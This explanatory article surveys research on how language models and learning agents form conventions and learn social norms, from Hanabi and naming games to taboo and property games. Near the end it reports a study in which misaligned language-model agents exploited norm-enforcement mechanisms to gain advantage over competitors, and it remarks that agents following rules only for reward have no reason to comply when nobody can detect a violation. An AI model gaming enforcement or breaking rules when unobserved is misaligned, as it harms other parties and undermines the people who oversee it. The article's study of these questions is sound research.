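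Rare conventions show most clearly how telling a system a convention differs from having it copy play. In three-player Hanabi, a finesse uses a hint to one player to make another player play a connecting card first. In counts by Chirra and colleagues, Will-Hanabi had a chance to do this on 0.35 per cent of turns and completed the finesse in 48 per cent of those cases. Astra's programs never completed one without the written conventions, but with them did so in 32 per cent of their chances. Fukushima and Puphal's clone lost most plays of this kind, which were rare in its data, whereas a written rule does not depend on how often the situation comes up.

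### Adding the program to self-play

The programs still played weaker Hanabi than neural networks trained by self-play, which average about 24 with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues suggest that it is hard to write code that tracks what a long history of play implies about the hidden cards. They therefore combined the two, training a network by high-entropy self-play to increase

> *J* + λ × the average of log π(*a′* | *h*),

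where *J* is the expected self-play score, *h* is what the player has seen and done so far, *a′* is the action that the written program would take, and λ is 0.2.

This objective has the same two terms as Lerer and Peysakhovich's 2019 objective. But their imitation term covered only recorded states, whereas the program can supply an action in every state the network reaches. The convention also comes from a text rather than observations of the group.

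| Program that guided training | With itself | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's | 24.31 | 23.98 | 20.98 | 21.69 |

The hybrid almost matched the best self-play agents in self-play and did better than anything else in the study with both kinds of bot. It scored higher with Will-Hanabi than the bot scores with itself, presumably because the network plays its own cards better. It also scored higher than the unguided programs with the human-trained bots, so those programs were limited partly by their skill at the game. The hybrid's advantage shrinks in larger groups, and with five players it averaged 20.03 with Will-Hanabi, below the 20.91 of Astra's programs.

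The text determines the convention in the hybrid, the language model turns it into actions, and self-play improves those actions while staying close to them. So the network does not need to represent H-Group's conventions as one solution among many.

### Why earlier models failed

These results reverse a slightly older finding. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on very small games. Some models chose each move directly, and others wrote a program in a single attempt without testing it. The researchers told every model that its partners would be independently developed.

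One test was the cat-and-dog game, in which Alice can use a free lamp to signal the animal to Bob or pay to show it to him. Paying guarantees a total of 5. The programs averaged 9.75 when they played both roles, 2.41 with other programs written by the same model, and −0.51 with programs written by other models. Most programs used the lamp, but they gave its signals different meanings. Some paired the cat, which comes first in the alphabet, with "on". Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they paired the cat with "off".

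In one game, Gemini 3 Pro identified two equally good codes, writing that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then arbitrarily chose the one in which the lamp meant a cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, treated the lamp meaning a dog as the natural convention. To do better, Gemini also needed to predict whether a stranger would choose the same code.

Models do not seem consistent in which choices they treat as natural. When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it showed the animal only about 5 per cent of the time, down from 75, and switched the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw. Translating the game into German or replacing "on" and "off" with "red" and "blue" also changed several models' choices, although the payoffs were the same.

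In another game, two robots have to get through a tunnel too narrow for both, so one has to wait while the other passes. Programs lost a point per turn. They averaged −11.5 when paired with themselves, but −21.8 when paired with programs written by other models. Hayler and colleagues compare this with a video in which two Waymo cars meet at a narrow passage and each keeps trying to give way to the other.

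To find out what had changed, Chirra and colleagues asked newer models to write a program in a single attempt, as in the earlier study. Astra's single-attempt programs beat the best older reinforcement-learning method in nine of ten settings, all except Hanabi, so better models explain much of the improvement. Testing and revising the program helped further, raising cross-play scores in 25 of 30 comparisons. For GPT-5.6 Sol in the simple test-time kitchen, the average rose from 69 to 155. Coding tools alone did not help. The first version that an agent wrote with them, before any feedback from play, outscored a single-attempt program in only eight of the 30 comparisons. In the wide test-time kitchen, Astra's first versions averaged 36, compared with 185 for its single-attempt programs.

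But newer models do not do better in every setting. When Hayler and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol choose Alice's move directly, it showed Bob the animal in at most 11 per cent of trials, much less often than GPT-5.2. The same model's programs did well in the grounded kitchens, where a cook faces a similar choice between a free code and a paid button. Perhaps the model coordinates better when it can test a strategy before committing to it, though the button also costs less relative to what the cooks can earn. For Claude Opus 5, more reasoning before each move was enough to raise the share of trials in which it showed Bob the animal from 0 to 74 per cent.

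### Principles and demonstrations

Hayler and colleagues also found a simple remedy. They added a short passage to the instructions telling the model to avoid any signalling code or division of roles that could be swapped for an equivalent one. They compared this with demonstrations of good coordination in three other games, from which a model would have to infer the principle. Four models then played the cat-and-dog game in all 16 pairings.

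The pairings averaged 3.3 points without demonstrations or a written principle. They averaged 4.3 with demonstrations, though some pairs still guessed wrongly. With the written principle, every game ended with the safe score of 5. Each pairing played only five games, so the benefit of the demonstrations is uncertain, but the written principle was clearly more reliable.

The principle doesn't mention cats, dogs or lamps, so the models had to recognise which actions it ruled out. But it was too strict for some games. In a ten-round version, players can try a signal, see whether it works and use it again. Two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 in this version without the principle and exactly 50 with it, because they gave up points for certainty in every round and never formed a convention.

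### Conventions in populations of models

A group of language models can also develop a convention. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, which researchers had already run with people. In each round, two agents from a population of 24 each pick one of ten letters. They gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its last five meetings, and its instructions don't mention a population.

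All four models tested reached a single shared letter, three of them within about 15 population-wide rounds. Populations of 200 agents also agreed. A large enough minority that always used another letter could convert everyone else.

The agents could do this with a simple rule. In one game with two letters, agents that matched in their first meeting kept their letter 99.4 per cent of the time, and those that failed to match switched 97.3 per cent of the time. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) replaces the language models in its naming game with tables that give the probability of each choice for each possible memory, without any reasoning about equilibria.

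The agents also departed from what the payoffs alone would suggest. After one sequence of two failed meetings, an agent chose the letter M 85 per cent of the time, but when the letters in that sequence were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Asymmetries like this made populations favour some letters, even when single agents showed no preference on their first move. Populations of one model, Llama 3.1, sometimes abandoned a letter that everyone was using and moved to a favoured one, although the first letter was an equilibrium and no agent could gain by leaving it on its own.

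Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may only be reproducing research in their training data. They described the game to 14 models and asked them to identify it. Most identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best choice after a successful move is to repeat that move.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argued in a published reply that the agents could not have learned from any text which letter to agree on, since all the letters are equally good. The models they questioned also assumed there was only one opponent. An agent with one opponent should stick to the first letter that works. If every agent in a population did this, the population would not reach agreement, because different pairs start with different letters.

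The reply shows that the models did not memorise the outcome, but they may still have learned the simple rule of repeating successes from pretraining rather than working it out themselves. The experiment is good evidence that conventions can arise among language models, but it provides little evidence about how the models understand them.

When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, every population settled on A, because nearly every agent picked A from the start. Whether this is a convention depends on the definition. If everyone had used B, the payoffs would have given them the same reason to continue, so the practice is arbitrary in Lewis's sense. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose a stricter test that populations always choosing A would fail, because it requires similar populations to actually settle on different behaviours when the experiment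 is repeated.

### When the partners want different things

Coordination is harder when each player prefers a different solution. In the battle of the sexes game, two players might score 10 and 7 if both choose A, 7 and 10 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. People who play it repeatedly often alternate between A and B, which would give each player an average of 8.5 per round.

*Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 did not take turns and kept choosing the option it preferred. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of agents played several rounds. By the end, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B was still largely uncoordinated. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), communication between agents improved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but tended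 to reduce it in the battle of the sexes, where results also varied widely between languages.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models coordinate better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing their own. In effect, a single instruction turns a language model into a modelling learner. The gain suggests that the models could already make useful predictions about their partners but did not always use them.

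All these models are well behind current ones, and the results in the kitchens suggest that their scores are a poor guide to newer models' abilities. The payoffs also matter here in a way they do not in the kitchens, where both cooks share every reward.

### Shared training as a common culture

Nearly all the language models in these studies learned from overlapping text, so two models may agree for the same reason that two strangers asked to pick the same date both name 25 December. This would help them work with each other and perhaps with people, but it would not mean that they could coordinate with any stranger.

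Shared habits help in some games. In one of Hayler and colleagues' card games, a safe choice earned 8 and either of two equally good codes earned 10. Methods that ignore labels have to take the safe choice. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched the letters A and C to the numbers 1 and 2 in order.

In another version of the game, only the reverse code, with A for 2 and C for 1, earned the full 10. The average score between models fell to 6.48 because some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order. Models faced a similar conflict when one lever was worth slightly more than the rest and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs.

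Chirra and colleagues tested whether their coding agents had memorised the benchmarks. They asked four models to name the six OvercookedV2 kitchens, draw them and explain the coordination problem in each. No model drew a layout exactly. The two Claude models named all six kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra named none and scored 0 for explaining the coordination problems. Astra's programs still beat every older method in these kitchens, and its poor recall makes it unlikely that they reproduced a published solution.

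The probes leave the broader question open because they test what a model can recall about a benchmark, and a model can share habits with others without recalling anything about it. Some of the programs show signs of such habits. One of Fable's programs has the informed cook stand on the left for the first recipe and on the right for the second, and another marks the top counter for the first recipe. A comment in one of Astra's programs describes its starting point as a "spatially aligned code". If many programs begin with the same sort of code, the experiments test their ability to adapt less than they appear to. The researchers say they could not separate the contribution of pretraining from that of other factors.

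The models already knew Hanabi conventions before being given them, scoring between 83 and 89 per cent on questions about H-Group's first level, and between 42 and 75 per cent when they had to apply the rules to example positions. Fable therefore had some knowledge of the bot's conventions when it scored 14.87 with Will-Hanabi. Supplying the text still added more than 5 points, perhaps because it identified the conventions this partner would use as well as restating them.

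One way to separate habit from reasoning is to shuffle the labels privately for each player, so that a shared preference for the first option no longer leads both to the same choice. Chirra and colleagues reworded the instructions for each run but kept the recipes and counters in the same order. Hayler and colleagues shuffled the labels in a game with five levers and ten rounds, where two players choosing at random would match twice on average. Copies of GPT-5.2 matched 7.2 times, and programs written by different models matched between about four and six times. Shuffling does not remove every shared habit, because after the first match both players have to continue in the same way, and most people and models would probably repeat the choice that worked.

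As another control, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) runs the battle of the sexes twice, exchanging the payoffs of A and B the second time. A player should change its choice if it follows the payoffs, but not if it favours the letter A.

Written conventions allow a stronger test. Researchers could invent a Hanabi convention that nobody has published, for instance by reversing which card a hint singles out, and describe it to the models in words. If the models followed it as well as they follow H-Group's conventions, they would be relying on the text rather than memory. The researchers could then change the rules of the game so that one part of the convention no longer made sense, without revising the text. An agent that only follows instructions would keep using that part, while one that understands why the convention works should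 expect its partner to abandon it and should be able to predict what the two of them will do instead.

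## Norms that are not solutions to coordination problems

Two cooks in Overcooked share every reward, so each wants the other to follow their convention. Under many social rules, though, people's interests conflict. A stranger caught in the rain would be better off with your umbrella, but she follows the rule against taking other people's things. Rules like this are norms, which people in a group expect one another to follow and may enforce by disapproval or punishment. Some norms are equilibria, so an equilibrium learner could in principle work them out. But looking for equilibria rules out fewer possibilities than in a coordination game, because punishment can make a great many rules stable.

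### Property

Suppose two people want an item worth 2 points. Each can insist on having it (Hawk) or be willing to share it (Dove). If both insist, they fight and both end up worse off than if they had walked away.

| | Dove | Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **Dove** | 1, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **Hawk** | 2, 0 | −1, −1 |

Sugden considers the rule "play Hawk if you already have the item, and Dove if you don't". When both people follow it, the possessor scores 2 and would score only 1 by sharing, while the newcomer scores 0 and would score −1 by fighting. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is an equilibrium. This depends on fighting being worse for the newcomer than giving way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the game, each fighter scores ½, so Hawk is the best choice whatever the other person does, and no newcomer would give way.

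Sugden's rule is not a coordination equilibrium, because the newcomer would score 1 instead of 0 if the possessor chose Dove. It therefore fails Lewis's requirement that everyone prefer general conformity. People still benefit from the rule, since two people who are each the possessor half the time average 1. Without such a rule, the only equilibrium that treats both players alike is for each to play Hawk half the time, which gives each an average of ½.

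Other rules would be just as stable, such as one where the newcomer always takes the item or one where the taller person does. Under the height rule, a short person never gets anything from a taller one but still does best by giving way. A learner that sees a tall man keep his umbrella cannot tell whether he keeps it because he is tall or because he had it first. Both rules are equilibria, so an equilibrium learner, like an imitator, needs to see more encounters, with records of who had the item first.

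### Reciprocity and punishment

Sugden's example of reciprocity is a pair of academics who exchange houses every summer. Each can look after the other's house or leave it in a mess. Suppose each scores 3 if both take care and 1 if neither does. If only one takes care, that person scores 0 and the other scores 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so in a single summer each academic scores higher by being careless, whatever the other does.

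If the exchange may continue, the two partners can follow a version of tit-for-tat. Both take care until one is careless. The wronged partner is then careless for a fixed number of summers, while the offender takes care and accepts the punishment. Afterwards both take care again.

If the punishment lasts one summer, a careless academic gains 1 this year, by scoring 4 instead of 3, and loses 3 next year, by scoring 0 instead of 3. Carelessness therefore lowers the academic's expected total score if the chance of another exchange is above one in three. An academic who refuses to accept the punishment also gains 1 and loses 3 a year later, so the same threshold applies, and above it the rule is an equilibrium.

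While both take care, each wants the other to follow the rule. After a breach, however, the offender wants her partner to forgive her, because she would then score 3 instead of 0. The two therefore stop sharing a preference for conformity exactly when someone has to enforce the rule.

The same two people could sustain many other arrangements. Both could be careless every year, or Ann could always take care while Ben skips every third summer, so that Ann averages 2 and Ben about 3.3. Both averages are higher than the 1 each would get if the arrangement collapsed, so the threat of collapse can keep Ann taking care if further exchanges are likely enough. This example illustrates the folk theorem, a general result in game theory that almost any pattern giving each player more than they could secure alone can be an equilibrium when the players are likely enough to keep meeting.

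Punishment can even sustain a rule that serves no purpose. Suppose wearing a hat costs 1, the group fines bareheaded people 2, and it also fines anyone who fails to collect a fine. Everyone wearing a hat is then a stable outcome, but so is nobody wearing one and nobody collecting fines.

This undermines a central step in the argument for equilibrium learning, that few of the possible patterns of behaviour are equilibria. In the country with ten connected kinds of junction, one observation was enough because only two of 1,024 patterns were stable. Where people can punish each other, a learner may have to learn each rule separately, and it also has to learn how the group punishes. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* points out that informal rules about enforcement vary substantially between societies.

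### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by what people expect rather than by what they do. In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*, she considers situations in which people's interests conflict but they could all gain by cooperating. A rule for such situations is a social norm in a group if enough members know of the rule and prefer to follow it when they have two kinds of expectation:

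- **Empirical:** they believe that enough other people follow the rule.
- **Normative:** they believe that enough other people think they ought to follow it. Some members also need to believe that others may punish them if they don't.

A norm can exist without anybody following it. Bicchieri cites Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers who had norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help that they would have to repay, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing the catch. A behavioural clone trained on records of the Ik would learn to mend roofs at night, but the records would contain almost no examples of people following the norm that explains why they did so. Prohibitions cause a similar problem, because a group that obeys one leaves no records of the forbidden act.

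Bicchieri argues that a norm changes the game for the people who follow it. In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player most wants to defect while the other cooperates. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, defecting alone third and cooperating alone last, so two norm followers are in a coordination game with two equilibria. If a norm follower scores these outcomes 3, 2, 1 and 0, she should cooperate when she thinks her partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so.

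An equilibrium learner could analyse this new game, but it would first have to know that people are playing it. If it knew only the material payoffs of a single encounter, it would predict that everybody defects.

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) tried to measure both kinds of expectation among language models in *Behavior is Not Enough*. They point out that the same cooperation could come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation. Twelve agents played 20 rounds in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the four. Each contributed token returned only 0.4 to its giver, but if everyone gave everything, each ended the round with 16 tokens instead of 10.

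After each round, the researchers privately asked the agents which contributions were typical and which were socially acceptable. Asking these questions alone raised contributions in all four models, by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens. Agents also tended to move towards the contribution they had called acceptable, slightly more than towards the one they had called typical. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, and often reported no clear view of what was acceptable.

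These results fit Bicchieri's account, but they are weak evidence that the agents had conditional preferences of the kind she describes. The researchers told the agents that they might adjust to "what seems to be expected in the group", then put each agent's answers into its instructions for the next round. A better test would change what an agent believes others expect of it while keeping the others' behaviour the same.

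### Whether stability can supply an "ought"

Bicchieri distinguishes two senses of "ought". Saying that people ought to drive on the right if they want to stay alive is advice about how to get what they want, whereas saying that somebody who divides a cake ought to divide it fairly states an obligation. Gilbert objects that Lewis's account leaves out the normative side of conventions. If there is a convention about how far apart to stand in conversation, people should stand that far apart, but Lewis's definition mentions only what people do, know, expect and prefer.

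Lewis had a reply, which Sugden later developed. Once a convention exists, each person prefers to conform and knows that the others expect and want her to. Other things being equal, people ought to do what satisfies both their own preferences and other people's, so she ought to conform. If she doesn't, others will see that she has acted against everyone's preferences, including her own, and will tend to reproach or distrust her.

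Part of this reply also applies to the property rule. The newcomer does best by giving way, and the possessor wants her to, so by Lewis's reasoning she ought to. It does not follow that the possessor ought to keep the item, because the newcomer would prefer him to share it. This seems right, since most people think owners may give their things away.

Gilbert answers that Lewis has shown only that conventions tend to become norms. Rational agents could all follow a convention in Lewis's sense without thinking that anyone ought to, and without reproaching anyone who didn't. Bicchieri doubts Sugden's assumption that people have a natural aversion to acting against others' preferences. She thinks it may be true among family and friends but hardly among strangers, where norms are most needed. In her view, norms survive in anonymous groups only if enough people accept one another's expectations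 as reasonable.

Gilbert's objection applies to many artificial agents. An agent that follows a rule only because doing so is its best response has no reason to follow it when nobody can detect a violation. By working out a group's equilibrium, the agent learns what others will do and punish, but it gains no motive to respect the norm beyond the rewards its designer has chosen.

### Learning taboos from punishment

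In *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) studied how reinforcement learners come to obey and enforce a taboo. Groups of eight agents foraged among berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the value of its later berries fell to 1 point, and this delay made it hard to learn which berry had caused the drop. Agents could also punish each other, in which case the punisher lost 20 points and the target lost 35.

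In some populations, the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate one looked a different colour to the others, and an agent that punished a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In other populations, a harmless berry was taboo as well.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry. With one, they first became good at punishing marked agents and then learned to avoid the berry. Adding a second, pointless taboo helped them avoid the poison even more, apparently because it gave them more offenders on whom to practise punishment. Punishing works the same way for every taboo, whereas an agent has to learn separately which berries to avoid. However, the extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, and the benefit was clearly significant in two of the ten stages the researchers compared.

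The researchers chose the taboos and had the simulator mark offenders, so the agents did not have to work out what the norm was. The agents also had no explicit model of rules or punishment. When the researchers put trained agents alone in a room with only one berry, the agents still tended to avoid the taboo colours, although nobody was there to punish them. This looks more like habit than a calculation about how others would respond.

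In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) also had agents learn the content of a norm. Each agent trained a classifier network to predict, from another agent's situation, whether the group would punish that agent. The classifier was trained on all the punishments in the group, which were public. An agent received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it didn't.

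The researchers tested this in a three-colour version of the berry field that Köster, McKee and colleagues used in 2020. Berries there grow fastest when they are all one colour. Half the agents got double the reward from red berries and the other half from green. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier were more likely than ordinary reinforcement learners to concentrate on one colour, and they earned more on average. They did not punish noticeably more often, so the improvement came from whom they punished.

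Some of these groups settled on blue, which no agent preferred. If agents happened to plant blue early on and punish those who planted nothing, the classifiers learned to classify planting blue as approved, and the group kept planting it. The method helped groups agree on a norm but did not ensure that the norm was good.

The researchers normally froze the classifiers partway through training. When they let them keep learning in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's score rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has suppressed a behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval. But a frozen classifier cannot learn that the group's norms have changed.

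### Inferring rules from behaviour

The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) learn rules without punishment. They assume that everyone shares some set of rules and infer those rules from what the others do. They update the probability of each possible rule using Bayes' theorem, as the agent in the narrow corridor did with a partner's convention. To judge how likely an action is under a rule, an agent works out how somebody who wanted apples but obeyed the rule would plan to act.

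Suppose a learner assigns a 5 per cent probability to there being a rule against taking apples from other people's land. It then sees somebody walk past ripe apples on a neighbour's plot without taking any. The learner expects this 95 per cent of the time if the rule exists and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. One such observation raises the probability of the rule to 20 per cent, and four raise it to 96 per cent.

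Like an equilibrium learner, this learner uses its knowledge of what people want, but it looks for behaviour that those wants do not explain. An equilibrium learner that knew only the material payoffs would look for a penalty that made leaving the apples alone worthwhile. No such penalty existed, because the agents had a built-in motive to obey any rule they believed in.

In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms about harvesting, cleaning a river and paying the cleaner. The learner considered 68 possible norms and, after 300 steps, had identified on average 83 per cent of those the agents followed. Earlier agents that learned norms by trial and error had needed millions of steps. The rule learner had an advantage in this comparison because it started with a model of the environment and a list of possible rules.

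Only 32 per cent of the norms the learner accepted were real. For example, the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, so nobody ever moved around while it was more than 55 per cent polluted, and the learner wrongly inferred that doing so was forbidden. It also remained doubtful about a real norm, the farmers' duty to pay the cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

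Three learning agents that started without any norms converged on a shared set of norms, many of which served no purpose. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan think this is probably because the agents disliked breaking any norm they believed existed. They note that if this dislike is strong enough, it can make any set of norms stable once the agents are confident that those norms exist.

In *NormGym* (2026), a newcomer pursues its own task in a community with a hidden norm, which it has to infer from what the others do and from public sanctions against itself or anyone else. The 50 norms fall into four families, which cover where agents may go, how they carry out procedures, how they act towards one another and who gets a contested resource. The sanctions are separate from the goals of the task, so the newcomer cannot work out the norm from the task alone.

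### When a norm loses its purpose

None of these experiments tested a change such as making the poisonous berry in Köster and colleagues' game harmless, but the way each learner works suggests how it would respond.

| Learner | If the others stop punishing | If the others keep punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | Avoids the berry until it trains on new records | Avoids the berry |
| Köster and colleagues' agents | Avoid the berry until they happen to eat one and go unpunished | Avoid the berry |
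| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents | Drop the rule after seeing enough others eat the berry | Follow the rule as long as others do |
| Modelling learner | Eats the berry once it predicts that nobody will punish it | Avoids the berry |
| Equilibrium learner | Eats the berry once it knows that the punishment has stopped | Avoids the berry, but can work out what the taboo costs the group |

The equilibrium learner can better predict which of the two situations will arise. In this game, punishing a marked agent earns 15 points whether or not the berry is poisonous, so the learner should predict that the taboo will continue even if the berry stops being poisonous. If agents punished only to protect one another from poison, the learner should predict that they would then stop punishing.

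Imitation is especially likely to preserve old norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* discusses a proposal to train robots on texts that illustrate a society's norms, such as children's stories. Stories from ten or twenty years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have gone out of fashion, and a robot that learned from them could help those ideas persist.

### When a norm does harm

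The property game shows why an equilibrium learner cannot judge a norm by its stability. If the rule "the taller person takes the item" were replaced with "members of the higher caste take it", no individual would gain by breaking the new rule, and each encounter would produce the same total score as if the possessor kept the item. But people in the lower caste would score 0 every time they met someone from the higher one. To object to the rule, the learner needs a standard of fairness, which the definition of an equilibrium does not include.

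Sometimes a harmful norm survives because people misjudge one another's views. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but wear one because each believes that most people think she should. Each may take the others' conformity as a sign of religious conviction. A system trained to imitate the women would reproduce the behaviour, and one that inferred their preferences from it might infer that they approved. A learner that represented people's expectations separately from their preferences could predict that the norm would weaken if people found out what the others thought.

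In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) found that misaligned language-model agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to gain an advantage over competitors, even though nobody had trained or instructed them to. Mechanisms the researchers designed to resist such exploitation did so in three simulated environments. A learner that treats every sanction as evidence of a norm could therefore learn the wrong norm from an agent that punishes others out of self-interest.

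It may also be unclear what the players want. Anagnou and Salge describe an AI agent that buys supplies for a firm. Its instructions are to "get a good deal", but its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither aim comes with a score. They argue that nobody can derive the norms among many such agents from a table of payoffs. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) partly addresses this with a simulation in which language models share a resource without seeing a payoff table and have to infer the consequences of harvesting and punishing from what happens. But the simulation still has payoffs, so it does not settle what an agent should value when there are none.

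Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents should follow learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones, and negotiate new rules when that is feasible and worth the effort. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) similarly proposes combining rule inference with contractualist reasoning about which rules the people affected could agree to. Members of the lower caste would have good reason to reject a rule under which they always lose, even though it is stable. They might accept the possessor's rule, and an equilibrium learner could check whether people would keep to it.
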